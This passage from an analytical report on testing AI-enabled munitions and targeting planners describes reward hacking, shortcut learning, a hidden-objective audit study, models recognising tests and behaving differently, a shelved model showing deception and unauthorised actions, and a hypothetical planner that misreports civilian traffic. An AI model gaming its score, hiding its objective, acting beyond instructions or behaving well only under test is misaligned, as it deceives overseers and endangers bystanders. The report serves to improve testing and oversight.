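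Suppose a certain combination of shadow and cargo makes the munition attack a truck, and the combination turns up in 1 of every 100,000 test scenes. The chance that it appears at least once in the 2,995 trials that R2 requires is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2,995 ≈ 0.03

Testers would miss the fault 97 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, they would need about 300,000 encounters, or 5,000 hours of flying.

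A munition with only this fault would also deserve to pass, since R2 allows 100 times as many wrongful attacks as the fault would cause. But the fault may not stay rare. If the trucks in one valley all carry that cargo and the combination appears in 1 scene in 20, the munition's error rate there is 5 percent, or 50 times the limit. An enemy who discovered the combination could also reproduce it on purpose.

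A complicated system may have many such faults. If the munition had 50 unrelated ones, each triggered in 1 scene in 100,000, testers would have a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one, but on average they would see only one or two. A single strange failure should therefore worry testers more than its frequency suggests, and fixing the fault behind it may leave dozens of others.

### Gaps in a stated objective

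In reinforcement learning, software learns to repeat actions that earn a high score. The score stands in for what the engineers want, but the software may find ways to raise it that they didn't intend. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The Department of Defense says in its AI guidebook that detecting and diagnosing this behavior is a key job for developmental testers.

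Suppose engineers train the munition's search behavior in a simulator that awards one point for each armored vehicle hit, but they forget to exclude burning wrecks. Hunting live tanks earns an average of 0.6 points per flight, while flying toward smoke and hitting wrecks earns 0.9 because wrecks don't move. Training will favor hitting wrecks, and the program's chart will show a 50 percent improvement. In battle, the munition would waste its warhead and endanger medics treating the crew.

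If a system can score well in the simulator without destroying working tanks, testers who look only at the score won't discover it. They also have to count the working tanks destroyed, which is what the army wants, and investigate when the score and the count diverge.

The human controls can also encourage unwanted behavior. If an aborted attack earns no points, training could favor dives from places where abort orders tend to arrive late, such as behind a hill. This could happen even if the software had no concept of an operator. R3 alone might not expose the problem, because testers usually choose where they send abort orders from, but they could look for the pattern in the flight records. If the radio link is weak over 10 percent of the box, about 10 of every 100 dives should begin there, and 30 would be far too many to explain by chance. Engineers could reduce the incentive by leaving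 aborted flights out of the score.

A well-known story about a misaligned weapon is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for forbidding strikes. News outlets reported the story as the result of a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that he was describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story illustrates how a badly chosen score could reward a terrible action, but it is not evidence that any weapon has behaved this way.

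### Right answers for the wrong reason

A system can learn the wrong objective even when it is scored correctly, because different rules can produce the same score on the same data. Suppose that in the training images, every tank has fresh track marks behind it and nothing else does. "Attack armored vehicles" and "attack whatever leaves track marks" then give the same answer on every image, and nothing in training favors the rule the engineers intended.

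If the test range has no bulldozers, the munition can complete 3,000 encounters without an error and still attack every bulldozer it encounters in use. In a bombed town where bulldozers clearing rubble account for 5 percent of the non-targets, its error rate would be 50 times R2's limit. This is an unusually dangerous form of distribution shift because, even in the new scene, the munition finds, follows and hits a bulldozer as competently as it would a tank.

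The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives a similar example of a vehicle that appears to recognize stop signs but is actually stopping for a certain shade of red. Tests measured the same kind of problem in Shaya's radar network, which could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

To learn whether a recognizer is detecting tanks or their track marks, testers have to separate the two by driving a bulldozer through the mud and parking a tank on concrete. More random trials on the same range won't do this. Testers can also edit images to run metamorphic tests, which the Department of Defense describes in the AI guidebook. In these tests, they change something that shouldn't affect the answer and check that the answer stays the same. If erasing the track marks cuts a tank's score from 0.95 to 0.4, the recognizer was relying on them.

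Other tools help testers decide what to erase. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a small change would alter the recognizer's score most. Another method makes many slightly altered copies of an image and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Both explain the recognizer's response only to one image and others close to it, so even a clear explanation for a tank in summer doesn't establish what the recognizer will rely on in snow. The guidebook calls for evidence that a model decides "for the right reasons", and recommends considering whether to keep the diagnostic equipment on fielded systems, since each retraining can change those reasons.

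### An audit for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model, a program that reads and writes text. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained the model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, even where the grading was wrong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective.

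Three teams found it within the three days allowed. They could examine the model's internals and training data as well as question the model. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to prove it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the least access.

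The task was also easier than a real audit because the researchers had created the objective partly by training the model on documents about flaws in the scoring software, and a search of the training data could find those documents. A text search would find nothing for a munition that had learned to follow track marks, because its training data would contain the marks only in thousands of photographs.

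The result is still worrying for military testers, because they may have no more access than the team that failed. The Department of Defense warns in the autonomy guidebook that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share it with independent government evaluators.

### When a system recognizes the test

All these methods are less reliable if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In the simplest case, a system makes wrongful attacks in 1 percent of real encounters but never when it recognizes a trial. The chance of seeing at least one wrongful attack in 2,995 trials then depends on how many it recognizes.

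| Share of trials that the system recognizes | Expected wrongful attacks in 2,995 trials | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

A system must recognize tests very reliably to hide the fault completely. But the table assumes that the chance of recognizing one trial doesn't depend on the others, and trials on one range have a lot in common. If the same feature identifies every trial as a test, the bottom row applies, and running more trials will not reveal the fault.

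Recent language models can often tell a test from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies whose models were compared over time, the newest model scored highest.

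Li and colleagues asked the question outright, so these figures measure whether a model can answer it, and a model that can may never consider it unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and they collected the real conversations from public sources, which may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic. The scores for real conversations were also sensitive to which model had written them, which accounted for about 11 percent of the variation.

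Some models have brought up being tested on their own. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was aware of being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognize the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple statistical test of the model's internal values separated test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

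A well-behaved system could recognize every test and still behave the same way outside them. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals connected with test recognition changed models' safety-related behavior. At least some models therefore behave differently when they recognize a test, and for those models a clean test record is weaker evidence than the number of trials would otherwise make it.

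### OpenAI's shelved model

Alignment tests, which look for behavior that developers did not intend, can still find serious problems. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

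Persistence helps a munition find a tank behind a barn, but it is dangerous if the munition keeps going after the operator's permission has expired. A test program that measured only completed missions would have rewarded persistence, the trait that worried OpenAI.

The case is good evidence that a developer can detect such behavior before release and act on it. It provides little evidence of how much the tests miss, since nobody can count the unnoticed faults in models that passed. The news reports don't give the error rates or thresholds behind the decision, so another organization couldn't apply the same standard.

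OpenAI had already tightened its process after an incident earlier in the year involving the AI company Hugging Face, pausing some training for two weeks and strengthening its alignment thresholds. For GPT-6 Astra, the preceding model, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's staff use it. The Pentagon's senior review can also block a weapon, but its checklists contain no equivalent test for a wrongly learned objective.

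Auditors can look for such an objective by reading a model's written reasoning, and the Pentagon's recordings of how a system reached a decision serve a similar purpose, but these methods may not be enough. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks auditors also need methods that don't depend solely on that reasoning. OpenAI based this conclusion largely on adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the findings don't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

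### How far the evidence carries over to weapons

Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, the example munition's recognizer just receives images and returns scores. It has no instructions to interpret, and its task doesn't require any concept of a tester. Size probably matters too. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to recognize tests rises predictably with model size. Language models can have billions of internal settings, while the AI guidebook puts vision models in the hundreds of millions. The recognizer is therefore very unlikely to deliberately behave well on the range.

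But it could produce the same result by accident. Suppose the range's safety staff paint a white number on every civilian vehicle, and some range photographs end up in the training set. The recognizer learns that a vehicle with a white number is never a target. It then never selects a bus on the range as a target and passes R2, although buses elsewhere have no numbers. The trials are as worthless as if the software had recognized the test. Testers can prevent this fairly easily by removing the markings.

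The evidence applies much more directly to a language model that plans attacks. Suppose a headquarters uses such a model to propose search boxes for the munition, and the model was trained on ratings from commanders in exercises. Commanders give high ratings to boxes with little civilian traffic. The model could earn those ratings by finding quiet boxes, or by describing busy ones as quiet. If it forecasts 20 civilian vehicles where 200 will pass, the commander accepts about nine times the risk to bystanders that the forecast implies. The model might also go beyond its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. For example, it might add fuel trucks to a target list that was supposed to contain only armored vehicles.

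Testers could compare the planner's forecasts with traffic counts during exercises, but a planner that detected exercises might forecast accurately only during them. A better check would be to save its forecasts from real operations and compare them with the vehicles that later drove through each box.

The Pentagon's testing rules are weakest for this kind of system. The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. The autonomy guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", and the 2024 manual on operational tests excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The AI guidebook discusses generative AI, but the Department of Defense describes testing it as "still in its infancy". A program office could therefore spend 50 hours test-flying a munition past trucks without a comparable duty to test the software that recommended where to send it.

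### What testers could add

With access to the munition's training images, a test team could search for tanks that always appear with track marks, or for buses that always carry white numbers. The Department of Defense's directive gives some support for requesting this access, because it calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and understand, to a degree that matches the harm a mistake could cause. An outside test team may not count as "relevant personnel", so a program office should write the access into the contract before the vendor has a reason to refuse.

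**Audits with planted faults.** Nobody knows what share of hidden faults a test team finds, but the Pentagon could measure it. One group would train faults into copies of the recognizer that never go into an armed munition, and another would look for them without knowing what they were. By the zero-failure rule, a team that found all 29 of 29 planted faults would show, with 95 percent confidence, that it finds at least 90 percent of faults like those.

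The results could also suggest how many real faults remain. Suppose the team finds 8 of 10 planted faults, along with 4 that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the recognizer started with about 5 real faults and about 1 remains. But people plant only faults they can imagine, so the real ones may be harder to find. If the team found only 40 percent of them, there were about 10 and about 6 remain. Because of this uncertainty, the audit would be more useful for comparing test teams and methods than for certifying that a munition is free of faults.

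**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a learned component. It is the least mature of these additions, but the only one that might reveal a fault before it affects behavior, which makes it especially valuable for testing a planner that may recognize tests. Researchers may find an internal signal that separates tests from real use, but that doesn't establish that the model will act on it. If they find no such signal, they may just have looked in the wrong place. Testers should run more trials when they find a worrying signal, and shouldn't accept a clean result as a substitute for trials.

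### Whether bounded use makes this unnecessary

A program manager could reply that none of this is needed if the army confines the weapon tightly enough. The proof behind runtime assurance holds even if the learned component's commands are deliberately wrong. The example munition has one warhead and can operate for only 20 minutes. If it searches a closed desert area that contains only enemy armor, a hidden objective can do little more than waste the munition. Auditors' time is also limited, and if they spend it looking for hidden objectives in a small recognizer, they might neglect errors caused by smoke and snow, which are much more likely to kill someone.

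This reply is convincing for the munition in an empty area. It is weaker on a road with traffic, because the monitor can't distinguish a bulldozer from a tank and every munition shares the same software. Suppose an army launches 200 munitions that each meet 20 non-targets. If a fault appears in 1 of 100,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 4 percent. But if the munitions follow track marks and each of the 200 boxes has a bulldozer at work, the army could lose 200 munitions and hit 200 bulldozers in a day, because the limits on each munition don't restrict how many make the same mistake. The commander could launch ten first and check what they hit, but the attack would be slower and lose some of its surprise.

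The reply is weakest for the planner. The commander's power to refuse an attack is what limits the planner, but the commander decides largely on information that the planner supplies. If the planner misdescribes a box, that error may lead the commander to approve an attack that should have been refused. A second source of information, such as traffic counts from a drone whose data don't pass through the planner, would make the commander's review a more effective limit. Without one, the planner needs an alignment audit more than the munition does, although current policy gives the munition far more scrutiny.
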